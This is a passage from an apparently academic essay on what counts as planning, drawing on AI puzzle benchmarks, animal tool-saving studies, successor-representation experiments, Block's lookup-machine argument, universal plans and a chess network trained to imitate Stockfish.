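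| Model | Reached the goal, main set | Reached it in the fewest moves, main set | Reached the goal, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 100% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 11.7% |

How many of the seven models can plan these puzzles depends on the standard for success. All seven reach the goal more often than not on the main set. Only the top three succeed at least 90% of the time at every length up to 40 moves, while Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reach that standard only on the 10-move boards. If planning requires finding a shortest solution, as the prompt asked, even Astra fails almost three times out of four.

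The class of tasks matters as much as the threshold. Cheng and Ling built their boards so that every move in a shortest solution brings some tile closer to its place. This let them certify the shortest length without relying on a model, but it also means that no tile has to move away from its place to let another past. A perfect score on these boards is therefore little evidence that a system can handle the kind of interference in the three-block problem.

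A system can also be strong in one planning ability and weak in another, which is a reason not to average them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed the answers of small open models to 1,040 questions about planning problems. Two separate skills explained the pattern better than one. The first is working out which actions are possible and what they change, and the second is working out which states can be reached and which conditions every plan must meet along the way. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first skill but had little effect on the second, and strength in one didn't make up for weakness in the other. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may look different. But if the skills don't compensate for each other, a sensible criterion would set a minimum for each ability.

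Critics of language models have also turned their attention to reliability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic, accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance. He thought the key question was how robust its ability to build models of unfamiliar worlds would be.

It seems better to base the threshold on the purpose of the attribution than on human performance, the obvious yardstick. A hospital that wants software to assign beds needs a very high p on a narrow class of tasks, while a psychologist who studies young children can accept a low p if the tasks are really new to the child. ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and Astra needed fewer than that on 96% of levels in the harness that kept its reasoning. The median is a reasonable standard for doing well, but it is far too strict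 as a condition for planning at all, because about half of the people who completed the level would fail to meet it.

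## Can learned habits pass tests meant to show planning in animals and people?

An animal that picks up a tool an hour before it needs one may be thinking ahead, or it may just have learned that picking up that tool tends to lead to food. Psychologists call the second kind of response a *habit*, meaning that past rewards have attached it to a situation and the animal can produce it without predicting what will follow. Several well-known experiments on planning tried to rule out habits, which has proved difficult.

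### Apes and ravens that save tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to push a plastic pipe into a slot to release grapes. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from the pipe and three useless objects. They sent the ape to a waiting room, cleared away whatever it had left behind, and let it back in an hour later with the apparatus unblocked. To get the grapes, the ape had to pick the pipe, carry it out and bring it back.

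According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, six apes had 16 attempts each and succeeded 7 times on average, ranging from 2 to 15. Two of them then faced a 14-hour overnight wait. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that Kuno, a bonobo, succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts, and Dokana, an orangutan, in more than half. In another experiment, the apes succeeded without seeing the apparatus when they chose.

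Mulcahy and Call also ran a control in which they rewarded apes for bringing the right tool back but gave them nothing to use it on. If the apes simply associated the tool with food, they should still have brought it. Two of the four apes never did, and the other two seldom did.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) ran similar tests on five hand-raised ravens. The birds learned to open a puzzle box with a stone and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. Ravens naturally hide food, so a specialised instinct could explain foresight about food stores. But they don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

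After this training, the birds chose between the useful object and three useless ones, then waited 15 minutes before they could use their choice. They picked and used the stone in 79% of trials. They picked the bottle cap in 143 of 144 choices and later traded 78% of those caps. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89% of the tool trials and 96% of the bartering trials.

Kabadayi and Osvath gave three further reasons to think that this wasn't habit:

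- *First trials.* The birds picked the useful object in all eight first trials (counting the stone and the cap separately) and went on to use it in six, before the test itself could have taught them much.
- *Self-control.* When the tray also held a small treat, the birds passed it up for the stone or the cap about 73% of the time. With no useful object on the tray, they always took the treat.
- *Sensitivity to delay.* When they could use the object straight away, they passed up the treat every time. If they had merely liked the object for its own sake, the delay shouldn't have mattered.

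### A simulated animal that can't look ahead

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, put a simulated animal through both studies. It learns two kinds of value:

- v(S→B), the value of doing B when it meets S; and
- w(S), the value of meeting S at all.

Suppose the animal does B in situation S and then meets S′, which has an inborn value u(S′), such as the value of food. Both memories then move a little towards what it has just found:

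- v(S→B) changes by α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]
- w(S) changes by α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Because of w, something that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, as a click does for an animal in clicker training. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*.

Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of the good food to 6. If every w starts at zero and we ignore the small penalty Lind gave each action, the w of the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time a simulated raven uses the stone on the box and gets food. The next time it picks up the stone and then meets the box, the w of the stone rises from 0 to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With enough training, both w values approach 6, and so does the value of picking up the stone.

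The animal usually chooses the action with the highest v. In Lind's formula, the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference in their values. Once picking up the stone is worth 6 and taking a treat is worth 2, the animal picks up the stone e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as it takes the treat. It therefore appears to control itself, although it has no impulse to suppress.

The model similarly explains the other findings used to argue against habit. The learning that matters for the first trial happened in training, when the real ravens had, for example, 35 rewarded exchanges with the bottle cap and a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. A long delay, even overnight, doesn't prevent success because what the ravens learned is stored in long-term memory. Performance should also improve without a delay, because every correct choice then leads directly to food.

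Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study. They picked useful objects well above chance, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real studies. Lind attributes this partly to training, because the ravens had more of it and had learned that the other objects were useless. The simulation also reproduced the ravens' drop in performance when the treat appeared and their near-perfect scores without a delay. Without conditioned reinforcement (w), the simulated animals never learned to pick up the tool, because picking it up isn't immediately rewarding, and they came to prefer the treat.

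The match was far from exact. The simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone, and their performance dropped less with the bottle cap. The worst fit was the apes' control experiment, where the real animals brought the tool back in only 2 of 16 attempts, fewer than the model predicted. Lind suggests that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would narrow this gap, but the misfit matters because Mulcahy and Call designed this experiment to rule out association. The simulation also assumes that the animals know how to move between rooms and hold on to objects, although carrying the tool out and back was a large part of the apes' task.

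Lind concludes that "one cannot rule out" associative learning as a full explanation of the two studies. This is weaker than saying that the animals relied on it. Stockholm University went too far when it announced in a press release that his study "rejects" human-like planning in ravens and great apes.

### What would count as an answer?

Before Lind's paper, Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf had criticised the raven study on similar grounds. Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?* reports two controls that Redshaw and Taylor had in mind. One is to offer the bird a second tool when it needs only one, since the spare has the same pleasant associations but no use. The other is to destroy the puzzle box in front of the bird, which makes the tool useless.

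Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) answered these critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. As Lind quotes them, they define flexible planning as making decisions about a future beyond the reach of one's senses, in an area for which one has no predisposition. This is close to a capacity criterion, and Lind points out that his model meets it. By this definition, evidence that ravens learn by association wouldn't rule out planning. But Kabadayi and Osvath had also argued that the first trials ruled out habit formation. That is a claim about process, and Lind's objection counts against it.

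Lind and Vinken asked in 2021 whether associative learning could be the general process behind intelligent behaviour in animals. One worry about simulations in such work is that they leave out what makes the task hard. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina illustrate this worry in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* with a study of cockatoos and a puzzle box. The birds had to remove a metal disc with beak and claws, but the model reduced this to a single yes-or-no variable. They reply that every model simplifies, and that researchers should state what each model omits and what is lost as a result.

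Johanni Brea and colleagues (2023) built two models of birds that hide food. In one, the bird replays past experiences in its mind, while in the other it only associates places and times with states such as hunger. Both models matched the behaviour of real birds in the laboratory, so those experiments couldn't distinguish between the two processes.

A new solution isn't conclusive evidence of planning either, because an animal can produce one by combining old habits. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* cites pigeons that learned, in separate sessions, to push a box and to climb on a fixed box to peck at a picture of a banana. Some later combined the two to reach the picture. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, however, argues that association alone can't explain all intelligent behaviour in birds, since chicks with no relevant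 experience can get round a barrier by first moving away from what they want. The chicks' behaviour is good evidence against a learned habit, but an inborn response might explain it as well as planning does.

### Changing the rewards or the routes

In both tool studies, the animals kept earning food during the tests, so they could keep learning. Lind recommends testing without rewards, as in *revaluation* experiments, where researchers change something after training and observe what the subject does before it can learn from the new results.

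Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the classic test. An animal learns to press two levers for two flavours of food. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and see which lever the animal presses when neither delivers food. If the animal chooses by predicting what each lever produces, it should avoid the one for the flavour paired with illness. If it chooses by how rewarding each lever has been in the past, it should show no preference. After extensive training, animals can fail to avoid the lever for that flavour.

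Researchers can change either what a place is worth or how places connect, and some learners can adapt to only one of these changes. For example, a game might have two doors. Door A opens into a red room, which leads to chest X with 10 coins. Door B opens into a blue room, which leads to chest Y with 2 coins. Three learners play until they reliably choose A, but they store different things.

- The *habit learner* stores a value for each place: 10 for door A and 2 for door B.
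- The second learner stores how often it expects to visit each later place, and separately what each place is worth. From A it expects one visit to X and none to Y, so A is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 2 = 10. These stored expectations are the *successor representation*, which one of the maze agents of Jensen and colleagues also used.
- The *simulating learner* stores single steps, such as "A leads to red" and "red leads to X", along with the rewards. It strings the steps together when it has to choose.

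The players next start several rounds in the coloured rooms, without passing through the doors. In the *reward revaluation* version, X now holds 2 coins and Y holds 10. The habit learner lowers its value for the red room to 2, but it hasn't been through door A since the change, so A keeps its old value of 10 and the learner still chooses it. The second learner recalculates A as 1 × 2 + 0 × 10 = 2 and B as 0 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 10, so it switches to B, as does the simulating learner.

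In the *transition revaluation* version, the chests keep their original contents, but the red room now leads to Y and the blue room to X. The second learner corrects its expectations for the two rooms. But its expectations for door A still include a visit to X, so it values A at 10 and makes the wrong choice, as the habit learner does. The simulating learner follows the route from A through the red room to Y, predicts 2 coins, and switches to B.

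In general, the value of a state s under the successor representation is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where R(s′) is the reward in state s′ and M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ from s. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* gives this formula, with later visits counting for less (the example above counts all visits equally). New rewards go straight into R, but a change of route requires a new M. As *Predictive representations* (2024) puts the trade-off, stored predictions make certain answers cheap, but only certain questions get accurate answers.

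### How people respond to the changes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people tests of this kind. In the first experiment, 58 participants watched short sequences of pictures that led to different rewards. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the routes swapped, and rated the starting pictures again. They changed their preferences more when the rewards had changed than when the routes had. But they still adapted somewhat to changed routes, which the second learner in the example couldn't do at all.

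None of the three learners fits this pattern alone, but a mixture of successor representation and simulation does. The mixture could also explain why people took longer to answer after a change of route, if they simulate more when their stored predictions are wrong. Momennejad and colleagues describe the successor representation as "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

People might instead always simulate but learn new routes more slowly than new rewards. The second experiment tested this by adding *policy revaluation*. In the door game, suppose the blue room has a side door to an empty chest, Z, which players have learned to ignore. Later, starting in the blue room, they find 20 coins in Z. No route has changed, so a simulating learner that is slow to learn routes should still switch to B. The second learner predicts no visits to Z from B, so it values B at 1 × 2 + 0 × 20 = 2 and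 stays with A. People did about as badly in this test as when routes changed, which counts against the slow-learning explanation.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from a larger experiment, in which 520 people searched a virtual apartment for cash or a virtual bar for drinks. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment coped well with changed rewards and just as well with the side-door type of change. After a change of route, they switched no more often than in a control condition where switching was a mistake.

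None of the models that Musial and colleagues had chosen in advance could produce this pattern, but two alternatives could. People might simulate but learn routes slowly, although the earlier experiment had seemed to rule this out. Or they might store the visits they would expect if they moved at random, rather than if they made their usual choices. In the door game, such a learner would expect an average of half a visit each to Y and Z from B. After the discovery in Z, it would value B at ½ × 2 + ½ × 20 = 11, slightly more than A. Musial and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fitted the choices somewhat better, but they arrived at it after seeing the results and say that the data aren't enough to decide between the two.

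So the two experiments agree that changed routes are harder for people than changed rewards, but not on why.

### Habits that pass for planning

Akam and colleagues showed how a habit can look like planning in a popular test called the *two-step task*. A player chooses between two buttons. The left one usually leads to place A and the right one to place B, but in 30% of rounds each leads to the other place. The player then makes a second choice there and may get a reward. The chances of a reward drift over time, so the player has to keep learning.

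Suppose the player presses left, lands in b by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A simple habit learner will tend to press left again, because pressing left was rewarded. A player who knows the usual routes will tend to press right, because right usually leads to b. Researchers often take a preference for right in such cases as a sign of planning.

But a player can learn a rule such as "after a reward in b, press right" by trial and error, without considering where the button leads. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learns such rules, and another that estimates which place is currently better and has a fixed response to each estimate. Both agents' choices showed much the same pattern as those of an agent that plans. In the simplified version of the task they studied, both also got more rewards than ordinary habit learners, so an animal with plenty of practice would have reason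 to learn such a strategy.

The original task gives players little reason to plan. The simulated planner earned a reward in 55.7% of rounds and the simple habit learner in 55.8%. The simplified version raised these figures to 64.9% and 59.4%. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a further improvement, which is to reverse the usual routes from time to time. A habit such as "after a reward in b, press right" then stops working whenever left becomes the usual way to b, while a planner can adjust.

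### What a profile of results can tell us

Even a player who passes every revaluation test may not be simulating anything when choosing. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates whether people update their stored values by replaying earlier experiences between choices. In the door game, a habit learner that had found only 2 coins beyond the red room could replay the step from A to red and lower the value of A before its next choice. The table shows what each kind of learner would do if it has learned the change and, in the last row, has had enough time for replay.

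| Learner | Changed rewards | Changed routes | New reward behind an ignored door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation, usual choices | Adapts | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation, random wandering | Adapts | Fails | Can adapt |
| Simulation when choosing | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| Habit with replay between choices | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |

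For a process criterion, the table is mainly useful for ruling out explanations. Success with changed routes rules out a plain habit learner and both kinds of successor representation, but not the last two rows, replay between choices and simulation when choosing. A process criterion may classify these two differently, because replay resembles the background planning that Bush and colleagues set aside, while simulation when choosing is decision-time planning. Response times might help to distinguish them, as might a test immediately after the change, which leaves no time for replay. Failure does not rule out simulation, since a player who simulates with an outdated map will also take the wrong door.

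Someone who uses a capacity criterion can read the same table as a list of abilities. A learner may be able to replan when rewards change but not when routes change. The tool studies tested only a small part of the list, because the ravens could succeed by choosing an object they had already learned to use for a reward they had already received.

The destroyed puzzle box would be a better test by either criterion. In Lind's model, the value of picking up the stone changes only when the animal picks it up and experiences what follows, so seeing the box destroyed would not affect its next choice. A raven that left the stone alone on the first trial after seeing this, but still took it when the box was intact, would have adapted to the change in a way this model can't explain.

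## Could stored answers do everything that planning does?

Lind's simulated ravens needed only a few stored values to do well on tests designed to detect planning. A system with far more storage might pass every such test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme version of such a system to argue that abilities alone don't make something intelligent, and much the same argument applies to planning.

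### A machine that stores every conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first repairs the test's weaknesses. Simple programs can fool human judges, and judges may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style. He therefore drops the judge and supposes that we can define a "sensible" reply. He also asks for the capacity to reply sensibly, not the disposition, because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid can still be intelligent. Under this definition, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

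He then describes a machine that meets this definition:

1. Programmers consider every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. There are enormously many, but the number is finite.
2. They keep those that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To keep the replies consistent, they might imitate one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
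4. When the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

Block thinks that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that the capacity isn't sufficient for intelligence, and that it also matters how a system produces its behaviour. He calls this view *psychologism*.

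Psychologism, as Ned Block defends it, denies intelligence only to systems that produce their behaviour by looking up stored answers. He accepts, for example, that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be intelligent. Applied to planning, his argument would show at most that looking up stored answers isn't planning, so it wouldn't show that planning requires search.

Hanoch Ben-Yami draws the opposite lesson in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the fault is in its linguistic behaviour, not its processing, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. His reply requires that an intelligent speaker can do something in conversation that the machine can't. Block had already considered two candidates. The machine can't discuss events from after the programmers finished, but neither can an intelligent castaway.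 It also can't continue beyond the hour it was built for, but the programmers could have prepared for a longer conversation, and no human could keep one going for five hundred years.

These answers assume unlimited storage. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of an estimated 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the other person might say. It still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ branches to cover that person's 50 sentences. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test such a machine could pass within the limits of physics. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds.

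Block's main reply to worries about the machine's size is that it only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He adds that a smaller machine might be enough, perhaps one that mixes stored replies with simple tricks, since people also get bored and answer badly. Shieber's calculation doesn't affect the main reply, but if he is right, an hour of sensible conversation is excellent evidence that the other party isn't a pure lookup machine.

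A defender of the definition could account for size by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without needing exponentially growing resources. Block answers that this already imposes a condition on internal processing, though a minimal one. The revised definition may also exclude people if it requires a system to avoid exponential growth altogether, because our own methods may only postpone that growth for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some version of the machine with stored answers may qualify too.

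### How large would a Sokoban table be?

Nobody could build the conversation machine, but a Sokoban table for one room is feasible. In an empty 8-by-8 room, there are 635,376 ways to place four identical boxes, and the player can stand on any of the other 60 squares. A table for one fixed set of targets therefore needs 635,376 × 60 ≈ 38 million entries. There are also 635,376 ways to place the four targets, so a table for every choice of targets needs about 2.4 × 10¹³ entries.

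Two bits can record one of four moves, so the first table takes up about 10 megabytes and the second about 6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Suppose a search program has filled in the second table with the first move of a shortest solution from each position, using an extra mark for positions with no solution. A system that looks up its moves in this table can reach any set of targets that is still reachable, recover if someone moves a box, deal with the boxes in a workable order and recognise a hopeless position. In this room, it has all four abilities that a capacity criterion might require, and it does no searching while it plays.

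What this table can do doesn't depend on how it was made. A Sokoban table produced by accident would play just as well, even though no program had worked through the goals to fill it in. Block similarly remarks that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Someone might object that no goal is new to the table, because the program that filled it in has already dealt with them all, but newness in this sense depends on the table's history rather than its abilities.

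Allowing for walls multiplies the number of entries by at least 2⁵⁵, because the boxes, targets and player occupy at most nine squares and each of the other 55 or more can be wall or floor. That brings the total to nearly 10³⁰ entries, which would fill about 10¹⁶ drives of 20 terabytes each. Even if only one entry in a million were worth keeping, those entries would still fill 10 billion drives.

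Guez and colleagues trained their network on levels of about this size, with four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid whose outer wall leaves an 8 by 8 interior. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest set. Even if it had encountered a different situation at every step, it would have encountered fewer than one in 10²⁰ of the situations the table has to cover, so it can't have stored a separate answer for each.

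A capacity criterion could exclude big tables by requiring that a system's resources not grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. This leads to a version of Block's dilemma. The simulating program from the small Sokoban level tries every sequence of moves, so the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If planning has to avoid exponential growth in any resource, that program doesn't plan. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth, the 6-terabyte table plans in the empty room. A limit on storage alone would exclude the table but not the program, but then we need a reason why a planner may use enormous amounts of time and not enormous amounts of memory. If the reason is that looking things up isn't planning, we are using a process criterion.

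### Universal plans for robots

Roboticists argued about large tables in the late 1980s for practical reasons. A robot's fixed sequence of actions may be useless as soon as something unexpected happens. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed giving the robot a *universal plan*, which specifies a suitable reaction to each anticipated situation. A planning program does the search and builds the plan before the robot starts work, and what then happens around the robot determines which parts of the plan it uses. A universal plan is therefore a policy for a fixed goal.

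Two years later, Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that such plans would be too big. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can distinguish 2ⁿ situations. Even if its only decision is whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible universal plans. Most of them need a huge circuit, because there aren't enough small circuits for them all. With 20 sensors, for example, there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ plans, but by Ginsberg's formula there are at most about 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ circuits with 1,000 gates. The number of gates a typical plan needs grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

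Ginsberg also doubted that everyday tasks were simple enough to be exceptions. Schoppers had imagined a baby who keeps moving the robot's blocks. Ginsberg pointed out that a person with this problem might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and that the best choice may depend on whose baby it is.

A computer running a planner is also a circuit, so the argument might seem to show that planning is impossible too. Ginsberg admits that his answer is delicate. He says that people can evidently work out what to do, and he expects that a machine could copy their methods if the world behaves predictably.

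David Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that a predictable world helps small circuits as well. The counting argument is about arbitrary functions, and would equally show that vision and business data processing are impossible. Real tasks have structure, which a circuit can exploit. Ginsberg had used the example of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", where a universal plan has to cover more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman wrote a program, Blockhead, that copies any stack of lettered blocks it sees. Given 45 blocks, it acts correctly in all 45! ≈ 10⁵⁶ configurations, although its central part has only 152 gates. (Philosophers also use "Blockhead" as a nickname for Block's machine, which works in almost the opposite way.)

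Blockhead uses visual markers to keep track of a few points in its view. One marks the block to copy next, starting at the bottom of the model stack. The program uses another to find a loose block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of that one to the table, adds the block to the new stack, and moves the first marker up. It never represents the arrangement of the remaining blocks, because that doesn't affect the next move.

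So a system can act correctly in an astronomical number of situations without a huge table and without search. But the 152 gates depend on a visual system that does much of the processing. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem used sensors designed for that problem. Chapman says his visual operations are general-purpose, except for the ability to handle letters, but the program as a whole can only copy stacks. He also accepts that many tasks require people to make plans.

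The dispute ended with some agreement. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, presented universal plans as a way to save time by using more storage, and considered either extreme undesirable. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that cover every situation from caches, which cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had never denied that preparing for likely events is practical.

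### What complexity theory adds

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, asked whether every planning task in a standard formal language has a universal plan that is both small and fast, meaning that its size and the time it takes to choose an action grow only polynomially with the size of the task. They proved that this is impossible unless the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, collapses to one of its lower levels. Most complexity theorists believe that it doesn't.

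The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the starting state. The puzzle is to set each of n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list is true. The planning task has a solution exactly when the puzzle does, so a small, fast universal plan would give a quick way to solve every such puzzle with n variables.

If we drop either requirement, the problem becomes trivial. A huge table arranged as a decision tree is fast, and an ordinary planner is small but may be slow. At each step, the planner can find a shortest plan from the current state, take the first action and start again. (With longer plans, it might keep doing something and undoing it.) A planner used this way also counts as a universal plan, since it assigns an action to every situation. Like a capacity criterion, the definition of a universal plan describes what a system does in each situation and leaves open how it does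 it.

Classical planning in its general form is PSPACE-complete, and so is Sokoban. These results describe how the resources needed for the hardest cases grow as tasks get bigger, so they don't show that playing Sokoban well requires search. For a room of any fixed size, a complete table of answers exists, however large. The results also don't rule out a compact policy that solves 99% of typical levels and fails on the rest. They constrain searching programs as much as tables, since no known planner solves every large task quickly. They do imply that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no small, fast policy can handle levels of every size and always recognise the ones that have no solution.

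Jonsson and colleagues also describe a universal plan that needs little memory and little time per step. It chooses actions at random until it reaches the goal. This works when every action can be undone, as in Blocksworld, though it may take exponentially many steps. In Sokoban, it would soon push a box into a corner, where the box could no longer be moved. A capacity criterion that limited memory but not the number of steps would count this random procedure as planning in Blocksworld.

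### A chess network that imitates a searching program

The near-perfect imitator that Guez and colleagues imagined lies between a table and a searching program. They suggested that a simple learned function would struggle to predict the value of every chess position, whereas a planner can search from whatever position it is in. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a learned function could do.

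The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, which searches through possible continuations. At a twentieth of a second per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would take a single processor about 24 years. The researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal option and takes the one with the highest predicted value, without generating any of the positions that would follow.

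The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, which included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a program based on AlphaZero's design, for comparison. Each of these two played both with its usual search and with only the network that estimates values.

| Program | Searches when choosing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
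|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate Stockfish | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The network learned a great deal from Stockfish but didn't match it. Its rating was 412 points lower, so by the usual formula for chess ratings, Stockfish would take about 91% of the points in a match between them. Search also added 478 points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's. The gap may not be permanent, since these results date from 2024 and larger versions of the imitating network did better than smaller ones. But Ruoss and colleagues suspected that closing it would take better designs or training methods, not just more scale.

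The network clearly didn't rely on stored positions. About 15% of the positions in the test games had also appeared in training, mostly from openings, but only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had. A table of the training positions would have no entry for the rest of the puzzles. But the network might recognise patterns rather than search internally.

One of the network's weaknesses resembles that of the 24-row Sokoban table, which left out the walls. The network receives almost no information about earlier moves, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround.

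This network arguably plans under the neuroscience definition mentioned earlier, but under Bush and colleagues' conditions it plans only if it also forms sequences of future moves internally.

### Does it matter who searched, and when?

Stockfish did its searching before the network played any games. Suppose a traveller works out on Sunday evening what to do if any of her trains is late on Monday, and writes the answers on a card. She isn't planning when she follows the card on Monday, but she did plan the journey. If a travel agent wrote the card, the journey is just as well planned, but she didn't plan it. Similarly, it seems natural to say that a robot that builds its own universal plan overnight has planned, although not at the moment when it acts, while a robot that receives a copy of the finished table hasn't planned at all.

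Timing matters more when something happens that the card doesn't cover. If there is a strike on Monday, the traveller who wrote the card can work out a new route from the timetable, while the agent's client may have to phone the agent. Similarly, a system that contains both a planner and its stored answers can add new answers, but a table alone can't. Whether a system plans can therefore depend on where we draw its boundary, for instance around the network alone or around the network and Stockfish together.

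A harder question is whether the network merely echoes Stockfish's intelligence. Block gives the example of Jones, who seems brilliant while playing two grandmasters at once but only copies each one's moves against the other. The chess network is different because, in most positions it meets, it has no Stockfish move to copy. Block also says that if we equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents did much to produce it. By that standard, the network's good moves in new positions are its own, even though it learned from Stockfish what a good move is.

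Success in new positions therefore answers the charge of echoing, but Block has a more basic objection to his machine. He would call it unintelligent even if it had been produced by accident and so echoed nobody, because its processing is so elementary. He thinks intelligent processing needs a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles, though he admits that he can't say much more about it. The network must do something richer than look up positions in order to generalise as it does. That doesn't settle whether it considers the future, which someone who holds a process criterion needs to know.

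A capacity criterion compares the network's abilities with the table's. The network handles far more situations than any table could store, and it responds to whatever its opponent does. But its input describes only a position and a move, so it can't be given a different goal, such as getting a knight to a particular corner. The 6-terabyte Sokoban table covers only one empty room but works for any of 635,376 goals there.

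## Does reaching many different goals require a model of the world?

A system that can reach almost any goal in its environment would seem to need some knowledge of how that environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because a machine can react to the world directly instead of using a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that limits this view. Under certain assumptions, anyone who knows what an agent would choose for a wide enough range of goals can work out approximately how its environment behaves. The theorem matters for choosing between the two criteria because it would mean that some abilities guarantee something about what is inside a system.

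### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where chance may affect what happens. Each action in a given state has some probability of leading to each possible next state. In Sokoban these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but when a robot pushes a sticky door, the door might open with probability 0.3. Richens and colleagues count any set of estimates of these probabilities as a world model if the error in the estimates is bounded.

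The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of these simple goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its *depth* n is the number of goals in the list. A *composite goal* joins several sequential goals with "or", so achieving any one of them is enough. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine in a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the depth of its longest sequential goal.

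The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far as input, and it doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every composite goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's chance. If the best policy would reach a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 54% of the time.

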